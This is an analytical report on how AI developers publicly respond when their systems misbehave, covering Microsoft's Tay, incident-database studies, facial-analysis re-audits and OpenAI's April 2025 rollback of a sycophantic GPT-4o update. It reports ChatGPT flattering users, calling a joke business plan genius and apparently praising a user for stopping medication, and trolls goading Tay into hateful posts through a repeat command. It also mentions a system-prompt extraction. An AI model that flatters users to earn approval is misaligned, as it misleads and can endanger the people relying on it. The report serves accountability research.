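# How AI developers respond when their systems' misbehavior is publicly exposed

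## What a public response consists of and how outsiders can check it

AI developers publish usage policies, design documents and launch assurances about how their systems should behave. Users, journalists or researchers sometimes catch a system doing something else. A behavior deviation is conduct by an AI system that departs from what its developer has publicly said it does or should do. The public response is whatever the developer then publicly does and says about it. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), xAI (the maker of Grok), Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have all had to respond to such deviations. Their responses range from withdrawing an update to naming a culprit to saying almost nothing.

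To judge a response, a reader needs to know roughly what the developer could have changed and how little of that outsiders can see.

### What sets a chatbot's behavior

The bottom layer is the trained model, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model produces the kind of text the developer wants. After training, these numbers normally stay fixed until the developer ships an update with a newly trained set. The system prompt consists of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's messages to steer the model's answers. Users don't normally see it, and the developer can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. The developer also runs ordinary software around both, such as filters that block certain topics, search tools that feed web pages into the conversation, or a cap on conversation length.

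Nearly all of this runs on the developer's own computers, where outsiders cannot inspect it. If a chatbot insults people on Monday and answers them politely on Tuesday, the developer may have retrained the model, added a line to the system prompt, or filtered the output, and these look the same in the chat window. It is also possible that nothing changed, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random and a single polite answer could be chance. Outsiders can account for this randomness by comparing a few hundred answers to the same question from before and after the suspected change, but only if someone collected the earlier answers. The comparison can show that the behavior changed, but not which part of the system was responsible. Finding that out takes an ablation, which means removing one component or instruction at a time to see which one causes the behavior, and only someone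 with access to the components can do that.

Which part of the system the developer changed matters because each kind of repair can fail differently. A filter catches only the phrasings that somebody anticipated, a line in a system prompt can disappear with the next edit, and retraining can change behavior that nobody meant to change. The chatbot that Microsoft built into its Bing search engine in early 2023 professed love to users and started arguments with them in long conversations. Digital Watch's *Not just bugs* reports that Microsoft limited the length of sessions and tightened the content filters. Both changes were to the software around the model, so the model itself could have stayed the same, and users had no way to tell from their shorter, tamer conversations.

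### The four parts of a response

It helps to take a response apart into the change to the system, the explanation, the material released and the promise.

The change might be a rollback (replacing a newly released model or setting with the earlier version) or a pause (switching off a feature or activity for a time, usually without restoring an earlier version). It might also be a silent fix, which stops the exposed behavior without a public notice, so the response consists only of the change. The explanation can range from a single sentence given to a reporter chosen by the press office to a full postmortem, the developer's published account of what went wrong, why, and what it will change. The material released is anything people can examine for themselves, such as the system prompt, source code, logs or test results. The promise is about what the developer will do from now on.

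A developer can do one of these parts well and another badly. It might repair a system well but explain the failure badly, or explain the failure honestly but offer no evidence. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studies the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about harm from AI systems, and uses the database's working definition of an official response. The definition requires the responsible organisation to acknowledge the incident directly and proactively. The organisation may also say what happened, why, and what it is doing to prevent a repeat. The definition covers the change, the explanation and the promise but not released material, so a company can satisfy every item in it with assertions alone.

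The legitimacy of a developer's decisions depends partly on whether outsiders can check its claims. A company that runs a widely used chatbot decides what answers many people get about politics, medicine or their own troubles, and most of those people have no say. When the answers go wrong and the company explains why, the people affected can contest the explanation only if they can test it. Otherwise, whether they believe it will probably depend on what they already thought of the company. This also hurts honest developers, because people can't distinguish their true explanations from false ones.

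### Five checking questions

The five questions below are specific to this report and measure only how far outsiders can check a response. They are not an industry standard or a legal test. A response may do badly on all five and still have been the right thing to do for users.

1. Does the developer give a specific cause that evidence could prove wrong? An explanation that fits every possible finding tells outsiders nothing about what happened.
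2. Does the developer release anything for inspection? Without material, outsiders have to reason backwards from the system's answers, which rarely single out one cause.
3. Can outsiders still reproduce the behavior and test the fix? Reproduction, making the reported behavior happen again under known conditions, is the most direct way to confirm a report, and to find out whether a repair works.
4. Does anyone else hold the evidence? If the developer has the only copy, it also decides which parts of the story anyone can ever check.
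5. Can outsiders see whether the developer keeps its promise? A promise with no visible sign of success or failure costs nothing to make.

### Tay, March 2016

An old case illustrates these questions. On Wednesday, March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a teenage girl, on Twitter and some messaging platforms. Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), and they went from jokes to Holocaust denial. Microsoft took Tay offline. That Friday, Peter Lee, the vice president of Microsoft's research division, published a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

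Tay is older than today's large language models and their system prompts, but it had similar layers. New America describes how Microsoft built it using machine learning on anonymized public data and material by professional comedians, and added prepared answers for some sensitive subjects. Microsoft also advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. An offensive tweet could therefore have come from the original training, from something Tay had learned in recent chats, or from a hand-written function.

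Lee apologized for the tweets and wrote that they did not represent "how we designed Tay". He explained that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". In the same paragraph, he wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack", and that it took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. Other companies have since pointed to their users too.

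Lee blamed a coordinated effort that exploited a vulnerability in Tay, but evidence could disprove only the claim of coordination. Coordination leaves traces, and BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reported that groups on the message boards 4chan and 8chan had joined in, along with people who simply noticed what was going on. Lee never named the vulnerability, as the Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out. Reporters had a good candidate, a "repeat after me" game in which Tay would post whatever a user typed. BuzzFeed News followed one user who tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark, got a deflection, and then got the remark by using the game. Tay would also circle a face in a photo and caption it, and users fed that function a picture of Hitler.

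The repeat game doesn't account for everything Tay said. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Washington Post cited this as a reply that Tay had not been told to repeat. *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) quotes two specialists who disagreed about whether Tay had learned anything. Kris Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, denied that it had learned or become racist, and thought it most likely reflected what people had told it. Caroline Sinders, who worked on chatbots for another company, called it "a really good example of machine learning". If Hammond was right, Tay needed suitable responses for certain words and topics, and if Sinders was right, it needed limits on what it took in from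 strangers and constant maintenance afterwards.

Lee's word "vulnerability" is compatible with both, and with the repeat game as well. If he had written, for example, that the game sent users' text to Twitter without passing it through the filters, anyone with a good set of the tweets could have counted how many of the offensive ones followed the command. A low count would have refuted that explanation. The word "vulnerability" is too general to be tested this way.

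Microsoft released nothing that would have settled the matter. Lee mentioned "a lot of filtering", user studies with diverse groups, and stress tests under various conditions, but he published no filter list, test result or log. Microsoft identified the training material only as "public data". New America argued that opening it to the public or an outside organisation would have allowed a check for accuracy and bias, though it conceded that people in an anonymized data set can sometimes be re-identified. That risk is a fair reason for care with the training data, but a much weaker reason for withholding a description of the flaw. Microsoft also ran similar bots in China and Japan, and if they shared Tay's flaw, security would have justified withholding the description until engineers had fixed it, but not permanently. Lee did not make that argument.

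Taking Tay offline stopped the harm, but it also prevented outsiders from testing whether the repeat game still worked. *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) reports that Tay briefly returned to Twitter on March 30, five days after Lee's post, and tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. The tweets then stopped and the account went private. Microsoft said it had put Tay online by accident during testing. Meyer saw no racism this time, only a tweet about smoking drugs in front of the police, but because the bot was stuck in a loop, the lack of racist tweets is little evidence that Microsoft had fixed the problem.

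Microsoft had deleted most of Tay's tweets by Thursday afternoon, one of them while The Washington Post was writing about it. Many survived as screenshots, according to AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016). Screenshots are an incomplete record because people saved the tweets that shocked them, and a screenshot can leave out the message that prompted the tweet. Without that message, outsiders can't tell whether Tay was repeating a user's words. Only Microsoft could see what the bot had stored from its conversations.

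Lee also promised that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was "confident we can better anticipate malicious intent". Outsiders could see whether Tay returned, but not whether Microsoft was confident or why. He also wrote that engineers were working on the specific vulnerability, but with Tay offline, outsiders couldn't tell whether they had fixed it. Richards and colleagues found the same gap in the few official responses they examined, including Microsoft's response about Tay. The companies said they intended to learn, but did not tell the public what they were learning or what they would do differently.

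More than a year later, Microsoft had a similar chatbot, Zo, which it had programmed to avoid politics and religion. Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent", and Microsoft replied that it had taken action to eliminate this kind of behavior. Lee's post had not named a safeguard that every later bot would carry, so the reporter could not check Zo for one. Zo's answer embarrassed Microsoft but did not show that the company had broken its word.

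## How often companies respond and what they do

Microsoft's signed blog post about Tay was an unusual response. In the most detailed count so far, researchers found no public statement from those responsible in about half of the incidents. Such counts use databases of AI incidents compiled from press reports, and the totals depend heavily on what researchers accept as a response.

### What companies do after an incident

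In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. They wanted to know what anyone did to repair the harm, so they counted actions by regulators, courts and users as well as companies.

They read all the entries and judged that 671 had led to a tangible result, such as a refund, a redesign or an investigation with consequences. From a random 200 of these they drew up a list of ten actions, which they grouped under four goals: acknowledgment (public outcry and statements by those responsible), attribution (investigations and lawsuits), remedy (penalties and compensation), and reform (design changes, removals of content or products, discontinuations, and changes to laws or policies).

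They then had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, read every entry and its linked articles and mark which actions had been taken and by whom. By this count, acknowledgment occurred in 54% of incidents, attribution in 47%, remedy in 15% and reform in 28%. The most common action by far was a public statement by those responsible, in 51% of incidents. AI companies (those that developed, deployed or sold the system) made a statement in 46.1% of incidents, changed the design in 10.3%, investigated in 6.8% and discontinued a product or feature in 3.7%.

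| Action | Share of incidents, by anyone | Share of incidents, by AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51.0% | 46.1% |
| Investigation | 33.7% | 6.8% |
| Lawsuit | 16.6% | 0.9% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11.4% | 9.2% |
| Penalty or dismissal | 10.8% | 1.1% |
| Design change | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| Public outcry | 9.0% | 0% |
| Change of law or policy | 7.5% | 2.7% |
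| Compensation | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| Discontinuation | 4.4% | 3.7% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that companies are more likely to manage perceptions than to correct anything. The figures fit that conclusion, but they would look much the same if companies often repaired their systems without telling anyone, because the 10.3% counts only incidents in which a design change became publicly known. A reporter who asks for comment will usually print the company's answer, but has nothing to report about a fix the company keeps quiet.

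The 28% for reform is also less impressive than it sounds, because it includes removals. Xiao and colleagues list removals under reform in their table of actions but discuss them under remedy. The other three reform actions add up to at most 238 incidents, or 22%, so the 28% must include removals. A company that took down one piece of harmful content therefore counts towards the same total as a company that redesigned its system.

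More seriously, the categories don't show whether outsiders could check a response. After a crash involving its autonomous driving system, Tesla released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. The startup Moodbeam, which critics accused of emotional surveillance at work, defended its product as a tool for supporting remote workers. Both responses count as statements, although only Tesla gave people something to examine. An internal review also counts as an investigation even if nobody outside the company sees the result. The chief executive of Figma, a design software company, launched a review of an AI feature that seemed to copy existing designs, and the company never fully disclosed the findings. Xiao and colleagues did not record how many of the 541 statements in their data named a cause that evidence could disprove, or included material that outsiders could examine.

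The language model also made mistakes. The researchers compared its answers with human judgments on 200 incidents, 20 for each action. It was right about whether the action had occurred 87% of the time and about who had taken it 79% of the time, with half credit for partly correct answers about who. Human coders agreed with each other 93% and 90% of the time, respectively. Half of the test incidents for each action contained that action, but most actions are rare in the full data, so false positives could make up a large share of what the model found. If it wrongly reported a design change in only 5% of the incidents without one, about 50 of the 112 design changes it found would be false, and ten test incidents without a design change are too few to rule this out. It could also have missed real ones. The 6.8% for company investigations is even less certain, because the model scored only 65%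 on who had carried them out. A difference as large as the one between 46% and 10% should hold despite these errors, but I would not draw any conclusion from the difference between 3.7% and 5.0%.

### Few companies come forward on their own

Richards and colleagues used the AI Incident Database's stricter definition of an official response and found that 48 of 962 incidents had at least one report tagged as a company response. They downloaded the database, which held 4,743 reports about those 962 incidents, on March 10, 2025. Its editors had begun tagging company responses in 2023.

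Most of the tagged reports were not official responses. Some described the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. Others quoted a company answering a journalist or a regulator, often by blaming somebody else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of running AI-generated articles under fake authors' names, its publisher said that an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. Epic Systems sold hospitals an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The algorithm made far more errors in one hospital than Epic had advertised, and Epic's spokesperson pointed out that customers could tailor it.

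Only five reports met the definition. They included Microsoft's post about Tay, Google's statement about Gemini's historical images, and a report from the operator of a security robot that ran into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre.

It is unclear how many tagged reports these five came from. Richards and colleagues count 163 in total, but they describe the official ones as "5 out of the 64 reports", without explaining the smaller number, and later as 5 out of 163. They also state that 97% of the tagged responses do not meet the definition, which is consistent with 163 but not 64. On either count, fewer than one in ten was official.

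This is compatible with the 51% that Xiao and colleagues found, because they count a single sentence to a reporter as a statement, while Richards and colleagues don't count it as an official response. Companies seem to answer often when a journalist asks but seldom come forward on their own. It is hard to tell how seldom, because the editors only started tagging responses in 2023, and a missing tag on an older incident may just mean that nobody looked for a response.

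Richards and colleagues also found that accountability was no greater when a responsible company could be identified. The same organisation had both developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with tagged responses. Much of this gap probably comes from the tagging. In 29% of the incidents with responses, nobody knew who had developed or deployed the system, compared with 9.4% of all incidents. Most incidents of this kind involve deepfakes, and the "responses" to them came from people other than the developer or deployer. Without these incidents, organisations that both developed and deployed the system account for about half of all incidents and slightly less than half of those with responses. The data therefore don't show that a clearly responsible company makes a response more likely, and they are only weak evidence that it makes one less likely.

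Pressure from someone with power over the company may matter more. Of the incidents that drew a response, Richards and colleagues found seven in which a company had harmed its own users. Legislators held the company to account in three of these, and the other responses were mostly insubstantial. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay offended users, but it launched a formal inquiry within a month when it had harmed another organisation. These are only a handful of cases, and the inquiry may have had other causes.

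### What the databases miss

Both studies' data end before April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users. The studies also cover car crashes, police software and deepfake scams as well as chatbots, so 46% is not the chance that a developer will say something after its chatbot misbehaves.

Relying on press reports distorts the counts in ways that are hard to correct. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, and the AI Incident Database takes its reports almost exclusively from English-language media. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or they ran out of time. A careful postmortem that a company publishes six weeks after an incident could easily be missing from the record.

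A newer count, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), covers far more incidents but measures what companies disclose in regulatory filings. It collected 9,001 incidents up to September 2026 and compared 1,901 of them with the reports that the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies must describe their material risks in these filings and may be legally liable for misstatements, so the filings carry more weight than a blog post. In half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Only 1% of incidents led to a revision that mentioned the incident, and the companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of incidents.

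Companies may have spoken publicly about more incidents than these low figures suggest, since the law only requires them to tell investors what a reasonable investor would consider important. A company can also disclose a risk without explaining a particular incident. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Allmendinger and colleagues count this incident as covered because filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, named that type of risk before and after it. Such general warnings don't help anyone find out what went wrong.

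*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) draws on 9,705 news articles from three incident databases. It puts denial and defensive actions in their own category, whereas Xiao and colleagues had grouped them with apologies. This is an improvement, but the category includes denials made with and without evidence, so it still doesn't record whether outsiders could check them.

Databases like these can't support rankings of developers. The documentation for *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of publicly reported failures of AI agents, states that its data do not support league tables of vendors or estimates of how common failures are. A company with many recorded incidents may have worse systems, more users, or more attention from journalists.

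### Testing a product again after exposure

None of these counts shows whether a repair worked. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested this for an earlier kind of AI product, software that classifies a person's gender from a photo of their face.

The Gender Shades study had tested such products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii in May 2017, using photos balanced by gender and skin type. All three made many more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published them in February 2018, naming the companies. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photos through the products again. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named.

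All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points on darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. Amazon's error rate was 8.66% overall but 31.37% on darker-skinned women, and Kairos's was 6.60% overall but 22.50% on darker-skinned women.

| Company | Gap between best- and worst-served group, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
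|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 points |

I think public exposure probably made the named companies fix their products. But Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, so they could not compare how fast the two groups improved. They had also picked Kairos partly because it had publicly engaged with Gender Shades, so the exposure had affected it to some degree too.

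The companies' replies were a poor guide to what they had done. IBM and Microsoft both cited Gender Shades when they released their new versions and emphasised the role of training data. The exact makeup of the new data remained unclear, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from it. IBM also published a set of principles, and Microsoft set up an ethics committee. Megvii appeared the least responsive, at least in English, yet its gap shrank by 30 points. In reply to a separate test by the American Civil Liberties Union, Amazon defended the technology and warned that it should not be outlawed just because some people might abuse it.

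IBM also reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on a replica of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, whereas Raji and Buolamwini had counted whichever gender the software rated more likely. They could find this discrepancy only because the product was still on the market and they had their own photos, which they had not shared with any company.

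Good results on a public test may not carry over to other tasks. *Saving Face* (2020) tested gender classification on a different set of faces and found a gap of 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, which had also updated its product after researchers named it. Clarifai, another company in the test, had a gap of 19.10 points. The study raises the possibility that such audits push companies to fix only the tasks that outsiders publicly test. Gender classification is a narrow task. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on matching two photos of the same person, it found false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

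## Rolling back an update: ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it had made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them at the expense of accuracy. A rollback takes the faulty version away from researchers as well as users. Raji and Buolamwini, by contrast, could dispute IBM's error rate because IBM was still selling the product when they tested it.

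ChatGPT's flattery clearly deviated from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the Model Spec has an entire section against sycophancy.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. It published no detailed list of changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The company mentioned better handling of memories, stronger science and math skills, and a more "intuitive and effective" model. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", but admitted that it "glazes too much", slang for being too flattering.

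Users posted screenshots over the following days. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, highlighted one in which ChatGPT said a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" was genius. The user who posted it said ChatGPT had also recommended putting $30,000 into the business. In one of the more worrying screenshots, described in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, ChatGPT appeared to tell a user that it was proud of them for coming off their medication.

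Altman soon conceded that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reports. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Free users got that version first, according to a post by Altman in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Everyone had it by late Tuesday.

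OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, said that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It did not describe how OpenAI tested the update or why the company approved it. A much longer post on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained both.

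### How the flattery got in

OpenAI explained in the second post that each update starts from a model that has already had its basic training. Engineers first train it to imitate good answers written by people or by other models, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

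The score combines several reward signals, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe, in line with the Model Spec, or popular with users. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

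OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the existing signals and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If users' ratings make up a fifth of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If their share rises to two fifths, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

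This explanation is specific enough to test, at least for OpenAI. The company wrote that it often tests adjustments separately before combining them, so it could have compared sycophancy in versions trained with and without the thumbs signal. Neither post contains such a comparison. OpenAI's account is also hard to refute because the company called it an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part".

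The posts also leave it unclear how new the signal was. In the first, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how it teaches its models in general. In the second, it wrote that the April update had added a reward signal based on this feedback. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the feedback in some other way, but outsiders can't tell whether it had.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

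Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of questions without involving users. It also runs A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new model and OpenAI compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. For the April update, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests. But an A/B test that counts thumbs-up clicks is a poor check on a model trained to earn them, because flattery raises both the training score and the test result.

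The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who talk to each new model at length in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". They said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

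*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives an account of the warning that is less favorable to OpenAI. The company wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return to the new version daily.

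The two accounts are compatible if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal review, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". If nobody recognized the flattery, OpenAI needed a better test, but if a team recognized it and lost the argument, OpenAI might have dismissed the results of a better test too. OpenAI has the Slack messages, which would probably show which of these happened.

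A test for sycophancy was possible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022 (Hill and Valentino-DeVries). Adler (2025), in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, agrees that OpenAI should have had such tests, but asks what they would have shown.

### Which version came back

OpenAI told users that they were back on an earlier version "with more balanced behavior". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI chose it because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates fits this account, and eWeek also reported that the problem seemed to stem from the March 27 update.

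The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead says OpenAI restored a version from November 2024. The March version is more likely, because OpenAI wrote that it had returned to "the previous GPT-4o version", which was not the November one.

If so, the rollback removed the worst of the flattery but not all of it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and describe the chatbot as a yes-man for some people throughout that spring and summer. Nobody has shown how many of these cases involved the restored version, or whether a less agreeable chatbot would have prevented them. But users who read that the problem was over had no way to compare the restored version with the one before it.

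The March version also complicates OpenAI's explanation. If the thumbs signal only entered training in April, it can't have caused the flattery in March.

### What outsiders could still test

After the rollback, outsiders could have reached the withdrawn model only through the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models. The Decoder noted on April 26 that one API option, chatgpt-4o-latest, was supposed to lead to whichever version ChatGPT was using. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever connected this option to the April update. Even if it did, the option would have switched back when ChatGPT did.

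OpenAI also offers dated snapshots, copies of a model that should not change. In March 2025 it said it planned to include its latest GPT-4o improvements in a snapshot. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), it had not done so by August 2026, and the newest GPT-4o snapshot was from November 2024. OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API on February 17, 2026, so outsiders can't test the April version or measure how much milder the March version was.

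A dated snapshot of a model may not stay the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024 as a judge of other AI systems and measured how strongly its verdicts shaped their preferences. Eight runs in May 2026 averaged 1.176 on this measure, but eight identical runs in June all gave exactly zero. The researchers concluded that OpenAI must have changed the model without notice. A fault in the software that read the judge's answers could also have produced the zeros, so more evidence is needed. Either way, researchers who rely on a snapshot have only the developer's word that it hasn't changed.

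Users saved many screenshots, but like the screenshots of Tay, these are an incomplete record. They also don't show the user's custom instructions or what ChatGPT remembered from earlier conversations.

The system prompt was the most useful thing outsiders saved. Someone known online as Pliny the Liberator got ChatGPT to reveal it before and after the Sunday fix, and Willison published a comparison. The old version included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". This seemed to confirm what Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had written: the company had "launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects".

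The employee's explanation was wrong. OpenAI later said that the phrase had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a stopgap during the rollback. Other observers noted that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer, which was good evidence against the explanation. But outsiders had only the two prompts, not the April model, so they couldn't test the explanation by running the model with and without the phrase. They had to wait for OpenAI to correct it.

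By the time of the rollback, the developer Tim Duffy had already created a sycophancy benchmark, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. His *Syco-bench* measures, for example, whether a model sides with the user over a friend in an argument, and whether it rates an idea more highly when the user claims it as their own. It compares models with and without the system prompt from the provider's website. With a snapshot of the April version, anyone could have used it to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the training.

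### Which promises outsiders can check

The two posts contain a long list of promises. Most concern OpenAI's internal decisions, which outsiders can't observe.

| Promise | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Let users choose between several default personalities | OpenAI delivered this in 2025 |
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | Some results, but not how they affect decisions |
| Block releases over bad behavior even when the numbers look good | Nothing, unless OpenAI reveals that it blocked one |
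| Give more weight to expert testers | Nothing, unless employees talk |
| Give long-term user satisfaction more weight in training | Nothing directly |
| Let volunteers test some updates early | A test phase, if there is one, but OpenAI promised it only for "some cases" |
| Announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT, with known limitations | The announcements, but not the updates that OpenAI leaves out |

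Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users can now choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". This is the easiest promise to check, but the choice does little to prevent flattery and may encourage it. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users complained that it was cold. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that Altman then announced a version with a personality closer to "what people liked about 4o".

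OpenAI also seems to test for sycophancy now. Wizwand's *Sycophancy evaluation*, a page of benchmark results, lists what appears to be a 69% drop in sycophantic answers for free users in early A/B tests of GPT-5. Only OpenAI can run such a test on ChatGPT's users, so the number must come from the company. It doesn't show whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

Independent tests of later models have had mixed results. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reports that GPT-5 had the top safety score, 87, on that benchmark. The benchmark's creator described GPT-4o as a "glazer". Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. But Wizwand's *Sycophancy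 detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* lists a sycophancy rate of 53% for the newer GPT-5.2 and 34% for GPT-4o. This result deserves less weight because the test was small and the site compiles other people's results, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance alone.

The tests disagree partly because they measure different things. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separately measures whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it echoes the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image. A model can improve on one measure and get worse on another. Many researchers also test models through the API. When Anthropic tested GPT-4o and other OpenAI models this way in 2025, it warned that many of its findings would not carry over to ChatGPT, which can have additional instructions and filters.

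*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models for sycophancy in longer conversations, where it mostly appears; 94% of the failures the paper cites came after the first reply. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of 390 scenarios with an ordinary system prompt, but only 3.1% with a prompt to put accuracy first. This makes it plausible that OpenAI's Sunday fix helped within hours. But the accuracy prompt also raised Astra's failure rate from 0.9% to 15.5% in 110 scenarios where the user deserved support. A developer could therefore make its model look less sycophantic by making it needlessly harsh, and a test that counts only flattery would miss this.

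None of these tests includes the April version, so they can't show how much OpenAI has improved since then. They do show that sycophancy remains a problem in its newest models. This doesn't break a promise, because OpenAI never committed to a particular rate of sycophancy.

The promise to block releases matters most and is among the hardest to check. OpenAI still has strong reasons to favor what users like. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. An executive with such a goal will find it hard to hold back an update when some testers think it feels off.

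### A thin explanation and a better one

Critics were unimpressed by the first post. Willison called it "relatively thin", though he found it notable that OpenAI had published anything about the problem on its news site. On OpenAI's forum, a user asked in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* when people would get "an actual understanding of the day-to-day difference in the model".

The second post changed some minds. Willison compared it to a good report on a service outage, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) credited OpenAI for its transparency. Adler welcomed OpenAI's plain admission that it had run no sycophancy tests before release. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the first explanation "paper thin" and the second far better than nothing, but objected that OpenAI had not promised to stop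 using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. He also quoted John Pressman, who argued that outsiders still could not tell whether this was a simple deployment mistake or a sign of something much worse.

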